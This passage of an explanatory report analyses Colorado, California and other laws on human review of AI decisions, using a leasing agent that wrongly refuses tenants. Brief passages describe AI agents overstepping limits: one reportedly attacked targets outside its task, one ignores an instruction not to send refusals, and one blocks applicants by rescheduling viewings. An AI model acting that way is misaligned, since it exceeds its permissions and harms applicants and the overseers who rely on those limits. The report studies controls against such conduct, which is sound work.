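The August draft would have limited this by banning the use of ADMT in a review. The ban makes sense if the agent would be judging its own work, since it might match the wrong court file again, but it makes less sense for a simple search that brings the reviewer an original document. The statute's definition of meaningful human review contains no such ban, so companies need to check whether the adopted rules do.

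Software can shorten the wait without taking part in the review. An agent that can refuse an applicant within minutes can usually send an accurate explanation just as quickly, if it has recorded its reasons. The applicant could then ask for a review the same day, possibly before someone else has signed the lease. In the calculation, sending the explanation on day 0 reduces wrong refusals before the first result from 680 to 440.

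## From one successful appeal to a corrected agent

Suppose the reviewer in Denver reads the court file, sees that the eviction belongs to someone else and approves the applicant. The company now knows that its leasing agent matches eviction records to applicants by name alone. The agent may already have refused other people for the same reason, and it will keep doing so until someone changes it.

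### What the company owes other applicants

In Colorado, section 6-1-1705 helps only the applicant who asked, and no other part of the Act requires a deployer to look for similar refusals, fix the agent or tell its developer. The Attorney General could not easily add such a duty, because the General Assembly gave the office power only to "implement and clarify" the Act. Summaries of the adopted rules by Barnes & Thornburg and PYMNTS mention no such duty, but deployers should check the text of the rules.

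California's section on appeals also covers only the individual decision. Under a separate duty to correct personal information, the screening firm may be told of the mistake, but it did not build the agent.

California does make businesses examine the system as a whole. A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must conduct a risk assessment, according to the National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*. The Legal 500 reports that this requirement is already in effect. The business must update the assessment after a material change to the processing. One reversed refusal would probably not count as a material change. But if the landlord discovers that its agent mixes up people who have common names, its existing assessment has probably understated the risk. Even a revised assessment would not require the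 landlord to reopen old refusals.

### Finding the others in the company's records

Colorado requires the company to keep much of what a search would need. Deployers must hold compliance records for at least three years, and those records should include copies of the thirty-day explanations, because a company without copies could hardly prove that it sent them. If the adopted rules kept the drafts' requirement of specific reasons, each copy should show whether an eviction contributed to the refusal.

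An employee could first look up which version of the agent refused the applicant. The change log might show that this version began matching records by name alone on 1 March. The employee could then collect every explanation since that date that mentions an eviction, and compare the date of birth in each court file with the one in the application. This search would find people who never asked for a review. If there were 900 explanations to check and each took five minutes, it would take 75 hours, or about two weeks for one person.

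The search depends on records that the landlord may not have. Under the Act, the records required of developers "include" version identifiers and change logs, whereas deployers' records "may include" them. A developer could therefore have a complete history of the agent while the landlord has no note of which version handled which application.

The deployer's list also includes documentation of "material mitigation changes", meaning changes that reduce a problem. A landlord that repairs its agent would be wise to record what it changed and when, so that it can tell which refusals came before the repair and need checking.

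### Getting word to the developer

The Act requires developers to tell deployers about limitations and updates, but it does not require deployers to report faults to developers. If the landlord reports a fault voluntarily, the developer's duty to inform deployers could lead it to warn the others.

A developer must describe the "known limitations" of covered technology, including when not to use it. Once the landlord has reported the mistake, the developer knows of one such limitation, that the agent confuses people who share a name. The developer must also notify every deployer, within a reasonable time, of changes to the technology's limitations or risk mitigation. A landlord in Boulder could then learn about a fault that a reviewer found in Denver, even if no Boulder applicant had complained.

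Repairing the agent could also require a notice. The Act exempts bug fixes that make no material difference to the output, but an agent that starts checking dates of birth will refuse different people, so the repair is probably a material update. The notice would also help the Boulder landlord's reviewers, but it would not oblige the landlord to reopen old cases.

This arrangement gives a developer some reason to avoid hearing about faults, since it only has to disclose limitations it knows about. Landlords could deal with this in their contracts, for example by requiring the developer to accept fault reports and respond within a week.

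### Individual rights and system-wide duties

Lawmakers can try to correct automated decisions by letting affected people object or by making companies and regulators examine whole systems. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for an individual right to contest these decisions, on the grounds of error correction, dignity and accountability. They modelled it on due process, the principle that people should have a fair chance to answer a decision against them.

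The Denver applicant could correct the error because they knew at once that the eviction wasn't theirs. Dignity concerns how the company treats the applicant, whatever the result. Someone who can give their side to a person with authority has taken part in the decision, even if the reviewer upholds the refusal. Accountability means the company has to justify the refusal to the applicant, and may have to admit that its agent was wrong.

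Critics, including Green, object that such a right leaves the work to the person who was harmed, and the low appeal rates in health insurance support this objection. An applicant who has just been turned down for an apartment has to understand the explanation, find evidence and write to the company while looking for somewhere else to live.

Supporters can reply that good design reduces this burden. A company could email a specific explanation with the refusal and let the applicant object by replying. An inspection of the whole system would spare applicants the work, but the inspector might not know that a tenant once paid late because the landlord had changed bank accounts.

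Individual appeals can miss faults that are visible only across many decisions. Suppose an agent refuses 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 600 of 1,000 equally qualified Black applicants. Every refused applicant has some weakness in their file, so a reviewer could defend each refusal. Somebody would have to compare the groups to notice the extra 100 refusals.

Kaminski and Urban propose their right in addition to system-wide regulation, so they don't have to claim that appeals would find this bias. Appeals can also help an auditor decide where to look. Ten successful appeals from people with the same surname would point to a fault that might not show up in an overall accuracy figure. Critics can answer that complaints are unrepresentative, because they come from people with the time and knowledge to make them. They can also object that a company may cite its appeals process as proof of fairness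 without correcting the agent.

Michigan's experience partly supports both sides, because appeals exposed the false fraud findings but did not quickly stop the program that produced them. The individual right is valuable in cases of mistaken identity because the applicant can prove the error. The critics have the stronger case when the problem is group bias or when people never ask for review. The 2024 Colorado Act would have used both approaches, but its replacement relies mainly on the individual right.

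Kaminski and Urban also distinguish rights that set a procedure from rights that determine the result. Colorado's right is mainly procedural, because the Act describes how a reviewer must work but lists no grounds on which they must reverse a decision. A landlord could accept that the eviction was somebody else's and still refuse the applicant for another lawful reason.

### Enforcing the right in Colorado

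Only the Attorney General can enforce the duties on notices, records, corrections and reviews. An applicant whose landlord ignores a request for review can complain to the Attorney General but can't sue under the Act. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

If the Attorney General thinks the company can cure the violation, the office must send the company a notice and give it 60 days to do so before suing. The Act does not define a cure. A landlord that had ignored 50 requests for review could offer 50 late reviews, but it might also argue that setting up a process for future requests was enough. The Attorney General could respond that a late review does not cure the violation for someone who has already lost an apartment, and sue without waiting.

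The office also doesn't have to offer a cure period for knowing or repeated violations. Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to specify that these words mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. That reading might help a company whose clerk forgets one explanation more than a company whose agent uses a faulty template and leaves the same information out of every explanation it sends.

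The cure period and the Attorney General's annual enforcement reports both end on 1 January 2030, when the Colorado General Assembly's repeal of the whole subsection takes effect. Barnes & Thornburg describe the cure period as lasting "through 2030", which is a year too long. The reports begin in January 2028, so the Act guarantees only two. They must give the number of lawsuits and cure periods, but nobody has to publish how many people asked for a review or how many refusals reviewers reversed.

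The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees. Even with help from its existing consumer protection staff, the department is unlikely to inspect many reviews. Attorney General Phil Weiser is term-limited and leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to keep the office's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

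### Discrimination claims

People can still bring discrimination claims under existing state and federal law. Section 6-1-1707 confirms that both deployers and developers may be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws when covered technology materially influenced the decision. The court divides the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for.

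Although the two companies can buy insurance, the Act generally voids contract clauses that would pass on the cost of their own discrimination. Both therefore have a financial reason to fix an agent that discriminates, while the right to review gives the developer no such reason.

A lawsuit can also address a pattern of decisions. Applicants may be able to obtain records about other people's applications and ask the court to order the company to change its practices. A reviewer under section 6-1-1705 needs authority only over the decision under review.

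Matching records by surname could produce more false matches in an ethnic group in which many people share a few surnames. Those applicants might have a discrimination claim, although the mistaken eviction record is not discrimination by itself. The landlord could not defend itself by showing that it offered everyone a careful review, because complying with the ADMT Act does not excuse violating another law.

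### Enforcement in California

The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state Attorney General can both enforce the ADMT regulations. The agency can fine a business through an administrative proceeding, while the Attorney General has to go to court. A rejected applicant can't sue a business for breaking the ADMT regulations, because the California Consumer Privacy Act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

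That act originally set the maximum penalty at $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional or involved a child under 16. Adjusted for inflation, the amounts for 2025 and 2026 are $2,663 and $7,988. The National Law Review gives the lower figure as $2,633, apparently a misprint, since the higher penalty is three times the lower one. The agency adjusts both amounts in January of odd-numbered years, so the next change is due in January 2027, when businesses must start complying with the ADMT rules.

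California's agency may give a business time to fix a violation but doesn't have to. If a landlord wrongly denied 200 applicants both an opt-out and an appeal, and the agency counted each applicant as one unintentional violation, the maximum fine at the 2026 rate would be:

200 × $2,663 = $532,600

The fine could easily exceed the cost of employing a reviewer. But it would be for the missing appeal process, and the agent's mistakes would not increase it unless they broke another rule.

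### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Elon Musk's xAI sued Weiser over the 2024 Colorado Act before legislators replaced it. The company argued that the law would force developers to redesign their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*. The US Department of Justice joined the case two weeks later. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said the law threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias".

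These arguments fit the new Act less well. It imposes no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and requiring a trained person to reread a rental application doesn't dictate what a developer's model should say. xAI might instead claim that the required explanations and documentation are compelled speech. It would probably need to amend its complaint first, which the court has allowed for.

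Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) granted a joint motion on 27 April to put the case on hold. It bars the Attorney General from starting an investigation or enforcement over violations of the 2024 Act, or of any replacement from the same legislative session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected motion for a preliminary injunction. The injunction would block the law while the case continues. Chung did not decide whether the law was valid.

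Law firms describe this order in conflicting ways. Jenner & Block writes that Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI. The firm may be describing the parties' agreement, but the order itself is not limited to xAI, so it protects a Denver landlord equally.

Under the order, whether the Attorney General can act on a violation depends on when it occurred, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) and Baker McKenzie report. Moore & Van Allen say that the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the ruling, which makes it sound as if the office could pursue earlier violations once that period ends. Suppose a landlord ignores a request for review on 1 February 2027 and the court rules for Colorado on 1 April. The Attorney General could act on violations that occur from 16 April onwards, but under this order could not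 act on the one in February.

Chung found that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties". That finding was reasonable in April, when the law had not taken effect and nobody had a right to review. It will be harder to defend from January, when applicants will have that right but the only official who can enforce it may not open an investigation.

The order gives xAI 28 days after "final adoption" of the rules to file its motion. Moore & Van Allen count from the department's adoption of the rules, which would put the deadline at about 18 December. If "final adoption" means the day the rules become final, 20 days after publication, xAI has longer.

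The firm also points out that xAI might not file a motion at all, which the order does not provide for. Without a motion there would be no ruling, so the protected period would have no end date. The Attorney General would probably have to ask the court to lift the restriction.

The order does not stop people from bringing discrimination claims or the Attorney General from enforcing other Colorado laws. It does not affect California's rules.

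### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

The Department of Justice's involvement in the case stems from Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which directed it to establish an AI Litigation Task Force. According to Mondaq, its involvement was the federal government's first attempt under that order to invalidate a state AI law. The president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. As of December 2026, the United States still had no uniform federal framework for AI at work, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

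The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement on AI systems whose outputs are steered toward undisclosed objectives, according to The Legal 500. The statement would be more relevant to laws that affect what a model produces than to a right to have a person reconsider the result.

If a court blocked all of Colorado's Act, the Denver applicant would lose the right to a review but could still dispute the screening report under federal law. If it blocked only the developer's documentation duties, the applicant would keep that right, but the reviewer might know much less about how the agent works.

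## Rules that require human control before an agent acts

Even if courts uphold Colorado's right to review, it comes too late to save the Denver applicant's apartment. Some state laws require people to act earlier. In a growing number of states, a clinician must consider a case before a health insurer can refuse treatment as unnecessary, and from July 2027 employers in California can't rely on software alone to dismiss someone. California also requires businesses to assess some technology before they use it, as Colorado's 2024 Act would have done.

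### Health insurance denials

California's SB 1120 has applied since January 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide medical necessity. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

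The ban on delay is useful against agents because an agent could delay a patient's treatment for weeks by repeatedly asking the doctor's office for more documents, without refusing the treatment.

SB 1120 lets a professional agree with software that recommends a denial, but the professional must consider the patient's case first. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, can't have done that. It is less clear whether a doctor who spends two minutes on an AI agent's summary has done so. The law sets no minimum time and doesn't expressly require the doctor to read the original records, so the doctor could claim to have complied without seeing a test result that the agent left out.

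The insurer must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. That professional may have to defend the decision by phone, and so has a reason to read the file first.

Washington has a similar law, *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since 11 June. It lets algorithms approve requests, but a human must review any denial on medical grounds. The insurer must answer a complete electronic request within three days, excluding holidays, or one day if it is urgent. Legislators therefore expected insurers to involve a clinician and still decide quickly.

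Arizona's law, in effect since 1 July 2026, is more specific about the reviewer's independence. A medical director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the law, *HB 2175*. Requiring individual review should rule out signing denials in batches. Independence is harder to prove, since a director who always agrees with the software might have reached the same conclusions alone. Utah will apply a similar standard from 1 January 2027, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

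Other states require less human control. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI output as the sole basis for a denial, while Maryland specifies what information an AI tool must consider and lets the state audit it. An Oklahoma proposal would have required human review but not necessarily independent judgement, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

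Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). One of them is Colorado, whose law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the ADMT Act, which exempts most health insurers.

SB 1120 also requires insurers to evaluate complaints, look for trends and correct the problems they find, a duty that Colorado's right to review lacks. Insurers must also periodically review how the software performs. If one patient's complaint showed that an agent had confused two people's records, the insurer would have to consider whether this had happened to others.

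### Dismissals in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives a January date, which is wrong for this law.

An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

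The human must do more than click "approve", but perhaps not much more, because they may corroborate the decision with the data that the system itself used. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a manager must find other evidence, such as performance reviews, but the statute lists such evidence only as an alternative to the system's data.

The evidence a reviewer checks can decide the outcome. In the National Law Review's example, software uses timecards to flag an employee as chronically absent, but the employee's file shows that they were on protected leave. A reviewer who opens the file will find the mistake, but one who checks only the timecards will see the same absences as the software and may confirm the dismissal.

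When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, his office promised "independent verification" (*McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). By August, his description omitted the word "independent" (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). The enacted text does not require the reviewer to be independent or trained, or to have authority over the decision.

If the reviewer lacks that authority, the employer probably fails California's human involvement test as well. An employer covered by the state's privacy law would then owe the employee an opt-out or an appeal under the ADMT regulations, which SB 947 leaves in force. The employer could avoid this by choosing a reviewer who can change the decision and having them analyse all the relevant information.

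SB 947 doesn't define "primarily relies", and the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that courts will deal with the gap. Once someone shows that the employer used the system for the decision, SB 947 requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules.

The employee receives a written notice with the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name a contact for questions. The employee can ask for a description of their own data but has no right to an appeal. The Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief to "maintain the status quo" during an investigation, which might let the employee keep their job until it ends. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

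The law covers public employers, which Colorado's Department of Law considers outside the ADMT Act. But it doesn't cover hiring or independent contractors, unlike the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). It also may not cover some of an agent's decisions about existing employees. If a scheduling agent flags someone as unreliable and gives them fewer shifts each week, the employer could argue that this is neither discipline nor dismissal.

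### A human decision before a tenant is refused

Neither Colorado nor California requires a person to decide before a landlord refuses a tenant. A rule like Washington's would require an employee of the Denver company to read the application and the screening report before the company sent a refusal.

Washington's approach would need a change for housing, however. Software can safely approve insurance requests while refusals wait for a doctor, because approving one patient's scan doesn't keep another patient from getting one. But an apartment can go to only one applicant, and if the leasing agent could approve people by itself, it might give the apartment to the next applicant while the first one's file waited for an employee. The rule would have to cover the offer to the next applicant as well as the refusal.

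The cost may be lower than it seems. In the earlier invented example, an agent for many landlords refuses 200 people a day, 8 of them wrongly. If an employee spends five minutes on each refusal before it goes out, the work takes:

200 × 5 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours a day

If 10% of the 200 ask for a review and each review lasts an hour, reviewing afterwards takes 20 hours a day. Reviewers then correct 8 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.64 wrong refusals a day. An employee who checked refusals in advance and caught a quarter of the 8 wrong ones would prevent two a day. Checking in advance prevents more wrong refusals than later reviews correct if it catches more than 8% of them.

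Early checks look better in these figures partly because so few people ask for a review. The figures are also based on the assumption that five minutes is enough to open the court file. The landlords would still have to offer reviews in Colorado, so the early check would add to their costs, though it should leave fewer mistakes to review.

### California's risk assessments

A risk assessment can reveal faults before a business uses an agent on anyone. California requires one before the first use of automated decision-making technology and an update at least every three years, even without a material change, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. A business that was already using the technology before 2026 has until the end of 2027 to complete its first assessment.

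The assessment must cover the technology's logic and output, according to BCLP's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA*. It must also identify negative impacts, such as discrimination or economic harm, and document any safeguards the business plans to adopt. The business must then state whether it will go ahead and who contributed to the assessment, according to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026).

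This could expose the leasing agent's fault before the first application. To describe the logic, someone at the company would have to find out how the agent links court records to applicants. If they learned that it matches them by name alone, they would have good reason to worry about common names. But the company could also write that the agent "considers rental history", which is true but doesn't reveal how it matches the records.

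An earlier, stricter draft would have barred a business from starting an activity whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's fact sheet *Risk Assessment Regulations*. The business would also have had to record whether it had checked that the technology worked as intended and didn't discriminate. Under the final rules, the goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits, according to the National Law Review. This goal is harder to enforce than a ban, especially when the business itself weighs the risks and benefits.

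The agency may also learn about an agent late. Francis and Gluck (2025) write in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, that businesses must regularly submit information about their assessments but hand over the full reports only on demand. The deadline for submissions covering 2026 and 2027 is 1 April 2028, according to Ogletree Deakins. An agent deployed in January 2027 could therefore run for 15 months before its owner has to report anything.

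A business that puts a qualified person in charge of each decision avoids this assessment and the other ADMT duties. EPIC (2025) objected to this gap because people tend to rely too much on software that assists them. The business may still need an assessment for another reason, such as handling sensitive personal information. For example, a landlord that collects Social Security numbers for background checks could need one.

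### The duties Colorado repealed

The 2024 Colorado Act would have required most deployers to assess each high-risk system at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change. Each assessment would have described the system's purpose, the data it used, its known limitations, its performance measures and its monitoring after launch, and analysed the risk of algorithmic discrimination. A separate risk management programme would have set out who was responsible for finding and reducing that risk throughout the system's life.

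The performance measures could have helped the Denver applicant most. If the company had tested the agent on 500 old applications with known results, it might have found several wrong eviction records. The duty to reassess after a change would also have covered an update that made the agent start matching by name alone, if the change was substantial. But the 90 days allowed for the new assessment would still have left time for many wrong refusals.

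The Act was mainly about discrimination, though, so a company might have compared only approval rates between racial groups. That comparison would reveal mistakes affecting people with surnames common in one ethnic group, but could easily miss mistakes spread evenly across all groups. Assessments also cost money whether or not they reveal a problem, and a company can treat them as a formality.

### Controls suited to agents

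Assessments take place before an agent starts work, and a human decision usually comes at the end. A company can also control the steps in between. The table shows how four such controls would apply to the leasing agent, with the closest state-law requirement for each.

| Control | The leasing agent | Closest state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | It can order reports but has no means of sending refusals or offers | California bars software from denying care as medically unnecessary |
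| Approval for listed actions | It prepares a refusal or offer, and an employee releases it | Washington requires human review before a medical denial |
| A delay before the outcome takes effect | It tells the applicant the reason and holds the apartment for 48 hours | In California, an insurer can't end care under way until the treating provider has agreed a care plan |
| Monitoring with power to stop | An employee checks a sample of refusals and can halt the agent | California businesses must stop processing the data of a person who opts out |

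None of the general automated decision laws compared in earlier sections requires a deployer to limit an agent's permissions, approve particular actions or wait before an outcome takes effect. Colorado's August draft came closest to requiring a delay, but its pause began only after the person asked for a correction or review. A California business could list any of these controls as safeguards in its risk assessment, but can choose others instead.

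**Limits on permissions.** A limit works best when a system outside the agent enforces it. If the company only instructs the agent not to send refusals, the agent may misunderstand or ignore the instruction. In an extreme example, GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its task, although OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off. If the leasing system blocks any refusal that lacks an employee's login, it matters much less whether the agent understands the instruction.

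The company also has to consider what the agent can achieve with its remaining permissions. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to reject applicants could still keep someone from getting an apartment by repeatedly rescheduling their viewing until it is rented to someone else.

A delay lets the applicant supply information before the outcome takes effect. In the Denver example, the agent could send the applicant the proposed refusal with its reason, "eviction in 2023", and the applicant could reply the same afternoon that the eviction was someone else's.

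The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already has a similar rule for hiring. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. Landlords only have to send a notice after refusing an applicant. Extending the hiring rule to housing would help applicants whose reports list someone else's eviction, whether a clerk or an AI agent made the decision.

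A delay costs the landlord about $60 for each day that an apartment renting for $1,800 a month stands empty, and the next applicant has to wait too. The landlord could reduce this cost by holding the apartment only when one disputed record is all that prevents the applicant's approval.

**Monitoring.** Watching for a jump in refusals won't help if the agent has made the same mistake since its first day. Checking a random sample deals with this problem. If 4% of refusals are wrong and an employee checks 20 a day, the chance that the sample contains at least one mistake within three days is:

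1 − 0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 91%

At five minutes each, this takes less than two hours a day. The employee still has to recognise the mistake and have authority to stop the agent. If they recognised it and stopped the agent on day 3, the agent would have wrongly refused 24 people, compared with 680 by the end of the first review in the earlier calculation.

### The European Union's oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws on automated decisions. Developers must design high-risk systems so people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

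The article requires a person to approve decisions in advance only for some biometric identifications, which two people must confirm. Otherwise, a company could comply by monitoring an agent closely. The article does require systems to be designed so that people can intervene, while Colorado's law leaves this to the deployer.

The rule is not yet in force for these systems because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list does not include choosing private tenants, but it might cover an agent that assesses applicants' creditworthiness.

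### Whether people keep checking

Businesses object that human approval removes the speed they bought an agent for. If an employee had to approve all sixty entries in the leasing agent's log, handling the application without the agent would be faster.

People who have to approve everything may also stop paying attention. Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which by default asks the user before taking certain actions. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The company responded by building an automated check that handles some of the requests in the user's place. This check may catch mistakes, but it isn't human control.

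Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. To measure carelessness, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful requests users approved. The increase in interruptions suggests that some people switch from approving each action to monitoring the agent as they learn where it goes wrong.

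Programmers are also better placed than leasing clerks to check an agent's work. They usually know what result they want, can test the code and can often undo a change. They also suffer the consequences when they approve a mistake, while a clerk who approves a wrong refusal may never hear about it. A clerk with 200 refusals to approve therefore has less reason to stay alert than the people in Anthropic's data.

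Supporters of prior approval can answer both objections by requiring it only for actions that are hard to reverse. In Anthropic's study, 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. The leasing agent could order the report, read the court file and draft the emails by itself. It would need an employee's approval only for the refusal and the offer to the next person, which are 2 of about 60 steps. With fewer requests, the employee would have more time for each one and a better reason to take it seriously.

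This answer is convincing for most of the agent's work, but somebody has to decide which actions belong on the list. If the agent classifies its own actions, it may treat an email to the applicant's guarantor as routine, even though the email may lead the guarantor to withdraw. A fixed list is more predictable, but it will miss actions that are harmful only in certain circumstances, such as postponing a viewing until after somebody else signs the lease. A company could start with a fixed list and add other harmful actions as monitoring or reviews reveal them.

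Approval also fails as a check if the employee sees only what the agent selects. A screen that reads "Refuse: prior eviction. Approve?" encourages the employee to approve without checking. If the screen also showed the applicant's date of birth next to the one in the court file, the employee could check whether the eviction record belongs to the applicant. SB 1120 comes closest to requiring this, because it specifies the information that the clinician must consider.

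### Laws on the most powerful models

California, New York and Illinois also have laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models, that address severe risks from a model rather than decisions about individuals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

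These laws could apply to the company whose model powers the leasing agent. They would not require the landlord to report anything, even if the agent wrongly refused 680 people, because the landlord is not a frontier developer and mistaken refusals are not a catastrophe. They are more relevant to agents that break into other organisations' systems, though most intrusions would fall far short of California's definition of a catastrophe.
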